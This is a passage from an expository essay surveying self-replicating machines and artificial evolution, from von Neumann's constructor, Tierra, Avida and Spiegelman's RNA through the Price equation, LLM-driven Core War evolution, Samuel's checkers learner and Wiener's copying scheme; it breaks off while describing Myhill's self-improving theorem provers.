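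The experiments are good evidence that reproduction, mutation and selection are not enough unless the things that reproduce have room to become more complex. They don't show that symbiosis is the only way to provide that room. Nehaniv (2005), in *Self-Replication, Evolvability and Asynchronicity in Stochastic Worlds*, describes another way, which is common in biology. When an organism acquires a spare copy of a gene, one copy can keep doing the old job while the other changes and takes on a new one. Barricelli's objection also doesn't apply to von Neumann's machines, because B can copy a description of any length. D can therefore become arbitrarily elaborate in principle, though it is difficult for random changes to produce such a D.

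### Evolvability

A design's evolvability is its capacity to produce variants that work and are sometimes better. Under the weaker definition in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015), a replicator is evolvable if it can produce mutants that also replicate, and one that can't will multiply but not adapt. Nehaniv's definition requires adaptive variation, meaning variants fitter than anything in the current population. If every possible D′ were worse than D but some could still replicate, the machine would be evolvable by the 2015 definition but not by Nehaniv's.

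Nehaniv notes that biologists had tended to assume that evolution would produce complex adaptations by itself. Computer scientists who used simulated evolution to solve problems found that it worked well on some and failed completely on others. Part of the explanation is how many digits must change at once to turn a working machine into a better one. If one particular change is enough, and u, the chance that a digit changes in copying, is 0.0001, about one copy in 10,000 will have that change. If the improvement takes two particular changes, and either one alone is fatal, both have to happen in the same copy, which occurs about once in 100 million copies.

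The form of the description affects this distance. Von Neumann recommended that a description list the steps for building the machine in order, rather than its pieces and how they fit together. Taylor calls the first kind a recipe and the second a blueprint, and argues that mutations to a recipe can have effects of very different sizes. A change to an early step may alter the whole machine, while a change to a late step may adjust only a detail.

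A blueprint for a gear wheel with 60 teeth might give the position of each tooth separately. One error would then misplace one tooth, and a good wheel with 61 teeth would require dozens of coordinated changes. A recipe might instead read "divide the rim into 60 equal parts and cut a tooth at each". Changing 60 to 61 would produce a complete, evenly spaced wheel in one step, but an error in the instruction for cutting a tooth would spoil all 60 teeth. A single change to a recipe can therefore make a larger improvement than a single change to a blueprint, or do more damage.

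Von Neumann didn't follow his own advice very far. The description in his manuscript gives a number for every cell of the machine, which is much closer to a blueprint.

Von Neumann's design is also fragile for other reasons. A, B and C have no spare parts, and their description has to be correct almost everywhere. The machine also needs empty surroundings. Von Neumann warned that "unforeseeable malfunctions" could follow if the area where a machine was reproducing ran into other active machines.

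In *Von Neumann Redux*, McMullin and Hasegawa of Dublin City University tested a design of this kind in Avida, a simulated world where small programs copy themselves into neighbouring memory and occasional processor faults cause mutations. Avida programs normally copy their own code directly, but the researchers wrote one with a separate coded description and a table for decoding it. They hoped to watch the code evolve. Instead, the program's descendants quickly degenerated into ordinary self-copiers, which took over because they skipped the work of decoding. A single mutation could cause this change, which surprised the researchers because several parts of the reproduction cycle had to work together.

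*Analysing the Mutational Pathways of a von Neumann Self-reproducer* (Hasegawa and McMullin, 2013) then examined the possible single mutations of the same program. The vast majority left it infertile, though the software used could not classify some of the mutants. The analysis was preliminary and covered one hand-written program, so another design might tolerate mutations better. Still, the results fit von Neumann's expectation that most random changes would be lethal. The degeneration into self-copiers shows that a change in the reproducing core is not always fatal, since it may leave a machine that reproduces in a more primitive way.

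Taylor suggests making reproduction more robust by moving the copier into the environment, which would copy any description in it. No mutation could then break the copier. But the environment would also copy every description equally well, so none would do better than another unless they differed in some other useful way, such as how long they last.

### Evolution on the grid

Cellular automata, the grids of simple cells that von Neumann introduced, have since produced self-reproducing patterns that do evolve. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* traces them from Langton's small loop of 1984, which makes only exact copies. In 1999 Hiroki Sayama published a variant called the evoloop, with two main changes to Langton's rules. He made the loops robust enough to survive many collisions, and he added a "dissolving" state for any situation the other rules did not cover. This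 state erased the cells connected to it so that debris would not fill the grid.

Collisions between evoloops can alter the instructions that circulate inside them, and the survivors pass the alterations on. Loops that reproduce faster and survive better become more common, although no part of the program measures how good a loop is. The rules are deterministic, so every run from the same starting pattern goes the same way. Since all the variation comes from collisions, evolution needs heritable changes that nobody selects in advance, but they don't have to be random.

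The evoloops evolved to the smallest size that worked. A later study found that they kept evolving long afterwards and were more diverse than anyone had thought. They still fall far short of the machines von Neumann hoped for, which would take on harder tasks. According to the review, nearly all such systems end up with one or a few dominant species.

Von Neumann's machine has not evolved in this sense. Its grid makes no errors, so variation arises only if someone edits the tape, as Yinusa and Nehaniv did. The review lists Darwinian evolution in a population of universal constructors as an open challenge, along with making the constructors robust to collisions and noise.

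### Designing replicators that do not evolve

Heritable variation is a risk for anyone who wants to get products from self-replicating machines. Edward Moore, an early automata theorist, made this point in *Artificial Living Plants* (1956), where he proposed machines that would live on the seashore, run on sunlight, and build copies of themselves from air, water and sand. He wanted to harvest them for their materials, as farmers harvest cotton. One made mainly of magnesium, for instance, would be a source of magnesium.

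Moore wrote that engineers did not understand genetics and evolution well enough to give a machine the ability to evolve. He also thought that the ability to mutate would be "a doubtful benefit", because the plants might take on undesirable characteristics. It seemed safer to him, at least at first, for every generation to use the same blueprints. His economic case didn't depend on improvement. If each plant produced one copy a year, one plant would become more than a billion in 30 years, none of them better than the first. He also wanted international controls, since even plants that never changed could fill the oceans and the continents.

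Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea of building machines molecule by molecule, argued that a self-replicating system of this kind need not be able to evolve, and that building one that could would be "a distinct and challenging goal" (quoted in Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004). His reason was that mechanical replicators have a more brittle organisation than organisms. Whether replicators can evolve matters because of the "grey goo" scenario, in which runaway replicators consume the living world.

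Freitas and Merkle reverse the advice on evolvability. If a recipe helps a design evolve, a blueprint should help prevent evolution. If von Neumann's machines needed a universal constructor to grow in complexity, a safe replicator should have a constructor that can build little besides itself. They conclude that it should be possible to build machines that replicate but cannot evolve.

This seems right as a claim about what is possible. Langton's loop replicates without evolving, and most mutants of the program in Avida were infertile. But this doesn't establish how secure such a design would be in use, and neither of the two measures is enough.

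Blueprints limit how much a single error can change, but a small change is often easier to survive than a large one. A machine with one misplaced gear tooth may run a little worse but still reproduce, and its offspring will inherit the misplaced tooth. A less versatile constructor can build fewer variants, but these may well include slight variations on the original. Lano's toy builder is far from universal, yet if one letter in its instructions changes, it makes a different strip.

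There is also some evidence that evolvability can arise without anyone designing it. *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators* (2015) examines replicators that arose by chance in Avida and reports that almost all of them could evolve, both by replicating better and by acquiring useful new traits. This is weaker evidence about factories or molecular machines than it may appear, because Avida's inventors built it for studying evolution, and a random change to an Avida program is much more likely to produce a working program than a random change to a gearbox is to produce a working gearbox. Drexler's argument is about machines like the gearbox. Still, the result suggests that a designer should test for evolvability rather than assume it is absent.

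A more direct protection is to stop errors from reaching the offspring. Suppose each of Moore's plants carried three copies of a 10,000-digit description and used the majority value for every digit. A wrong digit would get through only if two of the three copies were wrong in the same place. With u at 0.0001, the chance of this is about 3u² for each digit, or 3 in 10,000 for the whole description. Growing to a billion plants takes about a billion acts of copying, so about 300,000 inherited errors would still get through. With seven copies, four would have to be wrong in the same place, and the expected number of errors for the whole billion falls to about 0.04.

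So redundancy can make inherited errors extremely rare, though it requires a longer tape. But the calculation assumes that errors in the seven copies are independent. If a parent's faulty copier writes the same wrong digit into all seven, the majority vote will preserve the error from then on. The degeneration in Avida is a reason to take such faults seriously, because its designers had also thought that a single change was unlikely to leave a working reproducer.

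A designer could avoid the problem by sending the machines building instructions from a central station instead of storing the description in each one. A change in one machine would then usually end with that machine, as the blunt gear cutter did. Stopping transmission would also halt replication, but an error in the instructions would affect every machine built from them.

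## What selection rewards among replicators

When copying errors reach the offspring, some of the altered machines will probably reproduce faster than others, and selection will then favour the variants that leave more copies. A more capable machine may leave more copies than its rivals, fewer copies, or the same number, like the machine whose gear cutter had no effect on its reproduction.

*The fundamental units, processes and patterns of evolution* argues that replication "not only makes possible but necessitates evolution", because copying is error-prone. That seems right if evolution means a change in a population's make-up through selection and chance. But a population can evolve in this sense while its members become less capable on average.

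### The Price equation

Suppose a population contains equal numbers of two types of machine. Each type A machine has a capability of 1 on a fixed set of tasks and makes three offspring. Each type B machine has a capability of 3 but makes only one, perhaps because type B takes longer to build. All the offspring are exact copies, and the parents wear out after reproducing.

| Type | Capability | Offspring | Share of parents | Share of offspring |
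|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Mean capability falls from (1 + 3)/2 = 2 to (3 × 1 + 1 × 3)/4 = 1.5. Neither line of machines has got worse, and the number of B machines hasn't changed, but there are now three A machines for each B machine. After another generation there will be nine, and the mean will be 1.2.

In 1970 the geneticist George Price published a general equation for changes of this kind. It splits the change in the mean into two parts. The first depends on whether the more capable parents have more offspring. The second depends on how much offspring differ from their own parents, with extra weight for parents that have many offspring. In symbols:

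Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here z is a machine's capability, w is its number of offspring, and Δz is its offspring's average capability minus its own. A bar over a letter or an E before a bracket means an average over the parents, and the covariance, Cov(w, z), is the average of (w − w̄)(z − z̄).

In the example, w̄ and z̄ are both 2. For type A, (3 − 2)(1 − 2) is −1, and for type B, (1 − 2)(3 − 2) is also −1, so the covariance is −1. The second part is zero because the copies are exact. The change is therefore −1/2, and the mean falls from 2 to 1.5.

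If type B made three offspring and type A made one, the covariance would be +1 and the mean would rise to 2.5. Over later generations the mean would approach 3 but never pass it, because exact copying can't produce a machine better than the best existing one. Further progress has to come from the second part, through offspring that differ from their parents. Random errors usually make that part negative, because most are harmful. An engineer who made every offspring half a unit better than its parent would make the second part +0.5, just enough to cancel the loss in the original example.

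The Price equation is an accounting identity that holds for any population, so it can't predict whether capable machines will have more offspring. That depends on the conditions under which they reproduce, which several experiments have varied.

### Spiegelman's viral RNA

Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria and stores its genes in a strand of RNA. Inside a bacterium, the strand has to carry the instructions for the virus's coat and for part of the replicase, the enzyme that copies the strand. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, asked what would happen if the RNA only had to multiply as fast as possible.

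They put the RNA in a test tube with purified replicase and the building blocks of new strands, and kept it at 35°C for 20 minutes. Then they moved a small sample to a fresh tube with the same ingredients. They made 74 such transfers and cut the time in each tube in stages from 20 minutes to 5, so the strands finished soonest had the best chance of reaching the next tube.

The RNA could no longer infect bacteria after the fourth transfer. By the 74th, the strand had lost 83 percent of its length, and the replicase enzyme made new strands 15 times as fast as at the start. Most of the gain came from the shorter length, since about six of the new strands take as much material as one original. The enzyme also assembled material 2.6 times as fast, which Mills and colleagues took as a sign that the shortened strand worked better with it. The enzyme can't fully copy random fragments of the RNA,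 so the survivors must have kept the parts it needs.

Whether the RNA became less capable depends on the task. It could no longer make a virus, but it was much better at getting copied in a test tube. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* reports that it had lost all three of the genes it started with. *Protein engineering*, a review of methods for altering biological molecules, describes the same result as the rapid evolution of "a well-defined molecular property" and includes the work among the forerunners of using evolution as an engineering tool.

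*Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out that the RNA was not strictly self-replicating, because the replicase did the copying. In nature, a strand that lost its replicase gene would have to rely on enzyme made by other strands, but here the researchers supplied the enzyme, so the gene was a useless burden. The experiment therefore shows that selection can remove abilities that slow copying and contribute nothing to it, but not that every fast replicator will lose its abilities.

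A later experiment with the same system produced a new ability instead. *Constructive Approaches* describes how researchers added a little ethidium bromide, a chemical that partly blocks the copying of RNA. After 25 transfers, the RNA had three small mutations and resisted the chemical better than the original. Resistance spread because it now helped the RNA get copied.

### Tierra

In the test tube, selection acted on only one kind of molecule, and the enzyme never changed. Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, wanted to see what would happen with programs that contained their own copying machinery and could affect one another. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer with a memory of about 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with a single 80-instruction program that only copied itself. Once the memory was 80 percent full,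 a routine he named the "reaper" deleted programs to make room, starting with those that were old or made many errors. Mutations came from random changes in the memory and in copying.

In ordinary machine languages, almost any random change breaks a program. Ray made his language less fragile by limiting it to 32 instructions. He also had programs jump to a matching pattern of instructions instead of a numbered address, much as molecules in a cell bind to others that fit their shape.

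Parasites soon appeared. One arose from a single changed bit, which turned a marker in the middle of the program into the marker for its end. The mutant measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only those 45, leaving out the copying routine. Its offspring couldn't reproduce on their own, but Tierra allowed any program to run a neighbour's code, so they used the copying routines of full-length programs nearby. They were quicker to copy than their hosts and multiplied until hosts became scarce.

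Some programs of 79 instructions were immune to earlier parasites, but later a parasite of 51 instructions could live among them. "Hyper-parasites" appeared next. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control of the parasite's processor and used it to make more hyper-parasites, which drove the parasites to extinction. The hyper-parasites' descendants included programs of 61 instructions that could reproduce only beside others like themselves, and "cheaters" of 27 instructions that exploited this arrangement.

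Ray had planned none of this, and he wrote that the programs "invent their own fitness functions". That phrase fairly describes how varied the results were, but each invention is a way of getting copied or of stopping others from getting copied. Ray quotes the theorist Peter Cariani's warning that devices with criteria of their own "would not be useful for accomplishing our purposes". Ray's longer account, *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, describes his programs as "wild" algorithms "that do no useful work".

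The programs did get much better at copying themselves. In runs that favoured short programs, the shortest had 22 instructions and needed 146 processor cycles to reproduce, compared with 839 for the original. In other runs, the programs never got shorter than 27 or 30 instructions, however long the run lasted, presumably because every small change from there made them worse.

Selection for fast copying can also produce a more complex algorithm, even in a shorter program. The original program copied one instruction, checked whether it had finished, and went back for the next. After the system had executed 15 billion instructions, Ray found a program that copied three instructions before each check, a technique programmers call unrolling the loop. This program was less than half as long as the original and took six cycles to copy each instruction instead of ten.

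The direction of evolution also depended on the rule Ray set for allocating processor time. If every program got the same amount, selection favored short programs. If time increased in proportion to length, selection favored neither short nor long programs, and if it increased faster than that, selection favored long ones. One run under the last rule produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions. In terms of the Price equation, changing one number in the rule reversed the sign of the covariance between length and offspring. Longer programs were not necessarily more capable, and growth could be dangerous. Two communities died out after their programs had grown about tenfold while the mutation rate stayed the same, which is roughly what one would expect from the error threshold.

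### The Avida experiment

Avida, the simulated world in which McMullin and Hasegawa tested their program, is a descendant of Tierra that also lets experimenters give a program extra processor time for performing calculations. A program with more time copies itself sooner. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used this to study how a difficult ability evolves.

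The ability was a logic function named EQU, for "equals". A program that performs it takes two strings of 32 binary digits and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's language has only one built-in logical operation, "nand", which gives 0 when both digits are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five nands in the right arrangement, and the shortest program the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

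The eight functions simpler than EQU need between one and four nands. Performing a function that needs n nands multiplied a program's speed by 2ⁿ, so the simplest functions doubled it and EQU made it 32 times as fast. All nine functions were rewarded in one set of 50 populations, while only EQU was rewarded in another set of 50.

Every population started with 3,600 copies of the same program, which could reproduce but not perform any logic functions. Of its 50 instructions, 35 were blanks that did nothing. Mutation rates were the same throughout, and each run lasted long enough for almost 16,000 generations of the original program.

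| | All nine functions rewarded | Only EQU rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Populations | 50 | 50 |
| Populations that evolved EQU | 23 | 0 |
| Different programs tried per population, on average | 12.2 million | 21.5 million |

Both sets of populations had replication, mutation, competition and the 32-fold reward for EQU. The only planned difference was the reward for simpler functions, and EQU evolved only in the set that had it. The populations without it tended to have shorter programs and faster generations, so they tried nearly twice as many variants and had more chances to find EQU. Their failure in all 50 cases doesn't prove that EQU could never evolve this way. If the true chance were 6 percent per population, a set of 50 would still contain no successes about one time in twenty. But 6 percent is far below the 46 percent in the other set.

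The simpler functions mattered because EQU is too complicated to appear all at once. There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions, and the first programs to perform EQU typically relied on 28 instructions working together. Lenski and colleagues traced one line of descent in full. EQU appeared at the 111th step at which an offspring differed from its parent, in a program of 60 instructions. EQU depended on 35 of them, and 22 of those also served simpler functions. In 19 of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the first program to perform it differed from its parent by a single mutation, but only because earlier mutations had put the rest in place.

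No particular step was essential to evolving EQU, though a population seems to have needed enough useful steps within reach. The researchers ran 360 more populations in 36 environments, each of which did not reward one or two of the simpler functions. EQU evolved in 124 of these populations, including at least one in every environment.

Some of the steps were not useful when they happened. Just before EQU appeared in the line that the researchers traced, a mutation destroyed one of the simplest functions and cut the program's expected rate of reproduction by more than half. Only two programs carried this mutation. When the researchers reversed it in the first program with EQU, EQU disappeared too. A process that always discarded the worse of two versions would have discarded the mutation.

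The study also provides direct evidence that selection doesn't favour a difficult ability for its own sake. In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that produced EQU would have been harmful if EQU had carried no reward, because it broke simpler functions or made copying less efficient. Without that reward, the program that performed the hardest task in its population would, like a type B machine, have left fewer descendants than its parent.

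Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding convenient steps. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this, since it holds that complex features develop from simpler ones that were already useful. This is a convincing answer about biology, because they set out to test whether a complex feature can evolve that way and showed that it can.

The experiment is weaker evidence that replicating machines will improve without guidance. The experimenters chose the nine functions, ranked them by difficulty and made success at each one speed up copying. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (Taylor, 2014) describes this as engineering the drive towards complexity into the environment. A population of gear cutters would have no such graded rewards unless someone supplied them or the surroundings happened to provide them.

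### Barricelli's game players

Barricelli had tried to reward skill with offspring more than forty years earlier. In his first experiments, two numbers that landed on the same square produced a mutation. *From Idea to Reality* describes how he changed this rule in 1959 and 1960, on an IBM 704 computer in New York. The two groups of numbers that collided now played Tac Tix, a game in which players take turns removing counters from a square grid, and the winning group got the square they had collided on. Each group used a sequence of sixteen of its numbers as its strategy.

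The sixteen numbers were like von Neumann's extra device D, except that they affected reproduction. A better strategy won more squares and so left more copies of itself.

In several of the 1960 runs, a growing share of the groups played Tac Tix with some skill (anything above zero), but the gains were small and varied from run to run. In at least one of these runs, a parasite evolved that disrupted its host's further improvement. Perhaps skill had too little effect on how many offspring a group left. The game determined only which group got a contested square, so a group that played badly could still spread by other means.

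Barricelli didn't claim much practical value for the results. He thought they showed that groups would "learn" to operate whatever they were given in ways that increased their chances of survival. Nothing in the experiment would have improved a skill that didn't affect survival.

The game was also fixed, so the groups could never get better at anything except Tac Tix. Barricelli seems to have acknowledged this limitation. In 1987, he proposed a new design in which groups could evolve working parts, such as membranes, to control their surroundings. He left it for a future programmer to try.

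### What would keep evolution going?

Researchers in artificial life use the term "open-ended evolution" for a process that keeps producing new forms, with increasingly complex behaviour, and never settles on a best one. Life on Earth is the usual example. No artificial system had achieved it when Taylor reviewed the field in 2014. He found that after a burst of activity, such systems usually stopped producing anything qualitatively new. Every run of Tierra ended with only minor variations that made no difference to reproduction. The Avida experiment rewarded only nine functions, so a program that performs all nine can only become more efficient.

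One possible explanation is that the experiments were too small. Most had a few hundred or a few thousand individuals, and the largest Avida populations at the time had about 12,000, whereas natural evolution has had vast populations and billions of years. Taylor accepts that size probably matters but doubts that it is the main problem. He concludes that self-reproduction, heritable mutation and selection are not enough by themselves to explain the open-ended growth of complexity. Michael Conrad and Howard Pattee reached a similar view in 1970 after building an artificial ecosystem. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* also states that a population can undergo Darwinian evolution without much evolvability or open-endedness.

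Von Neumann treated contact between machines mostly as a hazard, but many researchers think it could keep evolution going. If a replicator's surroundings consist mostly of other evolving replicators, an improvement in one creates a new problem for the rest. Faster prey favour faster predators, which favour faster prey again, and there may be no point at which either side is good enough. Ray strongly supported this idea. He regarded adaptation to other organisms as the main force behind the diversity of life, and saw the parasites and immune hosts in Tierra as a first sign of the same process. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures that competed in pairs for possession of a cube. The contests produced elaborate bodies and tactics, which Taylor ranks among the most impressive results in the field, though the creatures were selected by score and didn't copy themselves.

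Co-evolution is probably part of the answer, but it doesn't guarantee progress. Tierra's 45-instruction parasite competed successfully even though it could do less than the program it came from. Opponents can also repeat the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each new strategy beats the last one but loses to an older one. The environment also limits how far an arms race can go. Programs in Tierra could find, read and run each other's code, but could do little else to one another. Taylor proposes giving virtual organisms a world with richer physics, where they could evolve new senses and new ways of acting on their surroundings. That might extend the arms race, but nobody has shown that it would make it endless.

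### Competing programs in Core War

Recent work suggests that the first replicators may be easier to produce than open-ended growth. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) cites *Computational Life* (Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024), which began with random programs in a very simple language. None of the programs could copy itself, and they had no set goal, but self-copying programs tended to appear as they interacted and rewrote one another's code. Such a program spreads because it copies itself, whether or not it can do anything else.

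Kumar and colleagues at MIT and Sakana AI tested what an arms race adds. They used Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors fight for control of a simulated computer. Its memory usually has 8,000 cells, and any warrior can overwrite any cell. A warrior wins by making its opponents crash while it keeps running. Some warriors scatter harmful instructions through the memory, some search for opponents before attacking, and others copy themselves to many places, which makes them hard to wipe out.

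Ray had thought that Core War programs were unlikely to evolve. He calculated that a single instruction in their language could take about 10¹¹ forms, so a random change would almost always break the program. Other researchers later evolved such programs anyway, mostly for small versions of the game. Kumar and colleagues replaced random changes with a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, which read a program's code and rewrote it in ways that might improve it.

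Their method works in rounds:

1. Start with one warrior.
2. Have the language model write and modify warriors, and test each one in simulated battles against the starting warrior.
3. Keep the best as the champion of the round.
4. In every later round, look for a new champion that does well against all the earlier ones together.

A warrior's score in a battle depends on how long it survives and how many others are still running. A battle between two warriors awards two points at a constant rate, split equally between those still running. If one warrior destroys the other at the halfway mark, the winner gets half a point for the first half and a full point for the second, and the loser gets half a point.

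A single round produced specialists, each suited mainly to the one opponent it evolved against. The researchers ran one search of 1,000 steps against each of 294 warriors written by people. Of these human-written warriors, 96 percent lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior, but the average evolved warrior could beat or tie with only 28 percent of them.

More rounds produced more general ability. Across 96 separate runs, the average champion matched or beat a growing share of 317 human-written warriors that had played no part in its training. One evolved warrior beat 80 percent of them. When each new champion had to face as many as ten earlier champions instead of only the latest, rock-paper-scissors loops fell by 77 percent.

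This is good evidence that competition can push programs towards a wider capability than a fixed opponent would, but weaker evidence that it can do so for ever. Champions from separate runs became more alike in performance but not in code, and within each run they changed less and less from round to round. The slowdown is partly due to the method, because adding one opponent to a long list makes little difference. The researchers call the tendency to converge weak, and estimate that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Still, the trend was towards a single all-purpose way of fighting, whereas open-ended evolution would keep producing new ways to fight.

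The search within each round also had to preserve variety. It grouped warriors by how many processes they started and how much memory they used, and kept the best warrior in each group, even if it was a poor fighter overall. The results got worse when the researchers kept only one warrior at a time. One reason may be that a poor performer can have better descendants, as in Avida's 111-step line of descent, which passed through a mutant that reproduced at less than half its parent's rate.

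The best warriors in Core War tended to run many processes at once, since an opponent has to stop all of them to win. Multiplying can therefore be a useful skill. But the copies a warrior makes during a battle disappear when the battle ends, and only the code of the champion, selected by score, goes on to the next round.

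## Machines that improve through learning or proof

A program can get better at a game without copying itself. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a checkers program running in 1952 and one that learned from its games by 1955. He reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of playing time, to play better than the person who wrote its program.

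### What Samuel's program adjusted

The program looked ahead from the current position, usually at least three moves, and scored the positions it could reach. It assumed that its opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the program, and it picked its own move on that basis. In the version that adjusted its own scoring, the score was a sum:

score = piece advantage + w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + w₁₆t₁₆

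Each t measured some feature of the board, such as how freely one side could move compared with the other, and its weight w set how much that feature counted. Samuel supplied 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time and kept the other 22 in reserve. It learned by changing the weights, including their signs, and by swapping features in and out. There are about 22 billion ways to choose 16 features from 38, before any choice of weights.

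A game averaged 68 moves, so its result gave little guidance about any single move. Samuel's program got most of its feedback from looking ahead instead. Suppose it scored a position at +4 and then, one turn later, got +9 by looking ahead. The later score took more of the game into account, so +4 was probably too low. The program would shift weight towards the features that had raised the first score and away from those that had lowered it. It did this gradually, using a running record of how often each feature had pushed the score in the right direction. A feature that ranked last eight times went to the back of a reserve list, and the feature at the front of the list replaced it.

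Samuel noticed a weakness in this feedback, which compared the program's scores only with each other. If the program had scored every position by counting the squares on the board, the score would never have changed, so it would never have seemed to need correcting, even though it would have been useless for choosing moves. Samuel prevented this by making piece advantage a permanent part of the score. He also fixed its sign because, he wrote, with the sign reversed the program could only have learned to play a "better and better give-away game".

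As a second check, the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its scoring after every move, while Beta kept the same scoring throughout a game. If Alpha won, Beta received a copy of Alpha's scoring. If Alpha lost three times, the program treated the adjustments as faulty and set Alpha's most important weight to zero. It made this large change because small adjustments can get stuck at a scoring that is better than similar ones but far from the best.

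This was the only copying in the arrangement, and the number of players was always two. The copy was no better than the original, but it gave Alpha a harder opponent.

In the first seven games of a 28-game test, Alpha won three and lost four, and the play was extremely poor. It won eleven of the next fourteen, and by then some fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable". It then lost five of the last seven. Alpha had not necessarily got worse, because Beta was by then using scoring that had won earlier games, and Samuel thought the program was close to being a better-than-average player. But the learning was erratic. Bad play by an opponent could mislead the program, and it ranked new features highest on too little evidence. After Samuel made it adjust its scoring more cautiously, Alpha won 18 of another 28 games, drew six and lost four.

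Samuel also tested a simpler kind of learning, in which the program kept its scoring method fixed and stored positions with their scores. If a position scored by looking three moves ahead later turned up at the end of another three-move search, the stored score effectively extended that search to six moves. With about 53,000 stored positions, this version played good openings and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel estimated that it would need at least 20 times as many positions.

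The version of Samuel's program with Alpha and Beta had a weak form of recursive self-improvement. Better weights made the look-ahead scores more accurate, and the program used those scores to adjust the weights again. However, the rules of the game, the look-ahead method, the 38 features and the learning procedure all stayed fixed. Samuel wanted the program to invent its own features but had found no satisfactory way to make it do so. He expected progress to slow as the scoring approached the best that the 38 features allowed.

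According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Samuel's work left a false impression that checkers was a "solved" game, and researchers largely ignored the game for more than 25 years. The program in his follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, had a better learning method and played much better, but still couldn't outplay checkers masters.

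### Wiener on learning and reproduction

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, discussed both Samuel's program and self-reproducing machines, but as separate topics. The 1961 edition of his *Cybernetics* added a chapter that covers learning first, as the simpler process, and then machines that propagate themselves. *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) also covers the two in separate sections.

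In the later book he defined a learning system as one that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones by some method, and adjusts that method to perform better by some criterion of merit. Without a criterion, it can't learn. His example was the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where winning has no meaning because the balls are hedgehogs that unroll themselves and the Queen of Hearts keeps changing the rules.

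Samuel's program met the definition. Wiener reported that after a day or so of practice it beat Samuel rather consistently for a while, until Samuel had some further instruction and could beat it again. Wiener also answered the objection that the designer had built in all the program's intelligence. He agreed that this was true in one sense, but argued that a designer who had foreseen all its new habits should have had no trouble defeating it.

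Wiener thought that learning and reproduction were "intimately related". He distinguished ontogenetic learning, in which an animal adapts to its surroundings within its lifetime, from phylogenetic learning, in which a species adapts over many generations through inherited variation and natural selection. Birds build nests and court mates correctly the first time, with little instruction, while humans rely heavily on individual learning. Wiener added that much of the phylogenetic learning of humans had gone into making individual learning possible. So evolution can produce a good learner, which then improves much faster than its species does.

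Comparing machine learning to natural selection is useful, but it makes the two processes look more alike than they are. Samuel chose the criterion his program had to meet, whereas natural selection, through which Spiegelman's viral RNA "learned" to discard its genes, has no chosen criterion.

Wiener also had a scheme of his own for copying machines, and it resembles learning more than it resembles von Neumann's design. He pictured a machine as a device that turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Take a "black box", whose inner workings are unknown, and a "white box" made of many standard components, c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, each with an adjustable weight. Feed the same random electrical noise into both. Over a long enough time, the noise comes close to every signal the black box might meet, so the black box's response to it reveals how it would respond to anything. The black box's output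 is, as nearly as one likes, a weighted sum of the components' outputs:

output = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + a₃c₃ + …

Wiener chose components so that the product of any two different outputs averages 0 over time, while the square of each output averages 1. Multiplying the black box's output by c₂ and averaging the result therefore leaves only a₂. A circuit can do this for each component and set the weights automatically. The white box then behaves like the black box and can serve as the model for another copy. Small inaccuracies pass from copy to copy, and Wiener pointed out that this is enough for heritable variation.

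This scheme starts with a white box that someone has already built, so it doesn't address construction. But it shows that copying and learning can use very similar machinery. Both Samuel's program and the white box have adjustable weights and a rule for setting them. Samuel's rule is meant to produce good checkers play, while Wiener's is meant to make the white box behave like another machine, so a perfectly adjusted white box is exactly as good as the machine it imitates.

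The white box copies what a machine does, so it would also copy whatever the machine had learned, provided the machine stopped learning during copying. In von Neumann's design, offspring inherit only what is in the description. *The Next Evolution* raises the possibility of copying a parent's "brain state", the state of its control systems after a lifetime of learning, directly into its offspring. A line of machines built this way could accumulate experience over many generations, with copying preserving the gains that learning produced.

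### Myhill's theorem provers

In *The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction* (1964), the logician John Myhill described a line of machines in which each generation is better than the last, without experience or selection. John Case, in *Directions for Computability Theory Beyond Pure Mathematical*, mentions two of the paper's variations on exact self-copying: machines that build mirror images of themselves, and machines that "deterministically evolve with each generation a better automatic theorem prover".

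A theorem prover here is a machine that prints the consequences of a list of axioms one after another. The improvement comes from a result Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A system of axioms is consistent if it doesn't lead to a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Gödel showed how to express "this system is consistent" as a statement about whole numbers. He also showed that a consistent system can't prove that statement about itself if a machine can list its axioms and they include enough arithmetic.

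Let T₀ be a system of arithmetic whose axioms are all true, and write Con(T) for the statement that T is consistent. With von Neumann's design and Gödel's result, an engineer could set up the line like this:

1. Machine M₀ has the axioms T₀ and prints their consequences.
2. M₀ writes out Con(T₀). This is a mechanical task, because the statement depends only on the text of the axioms.
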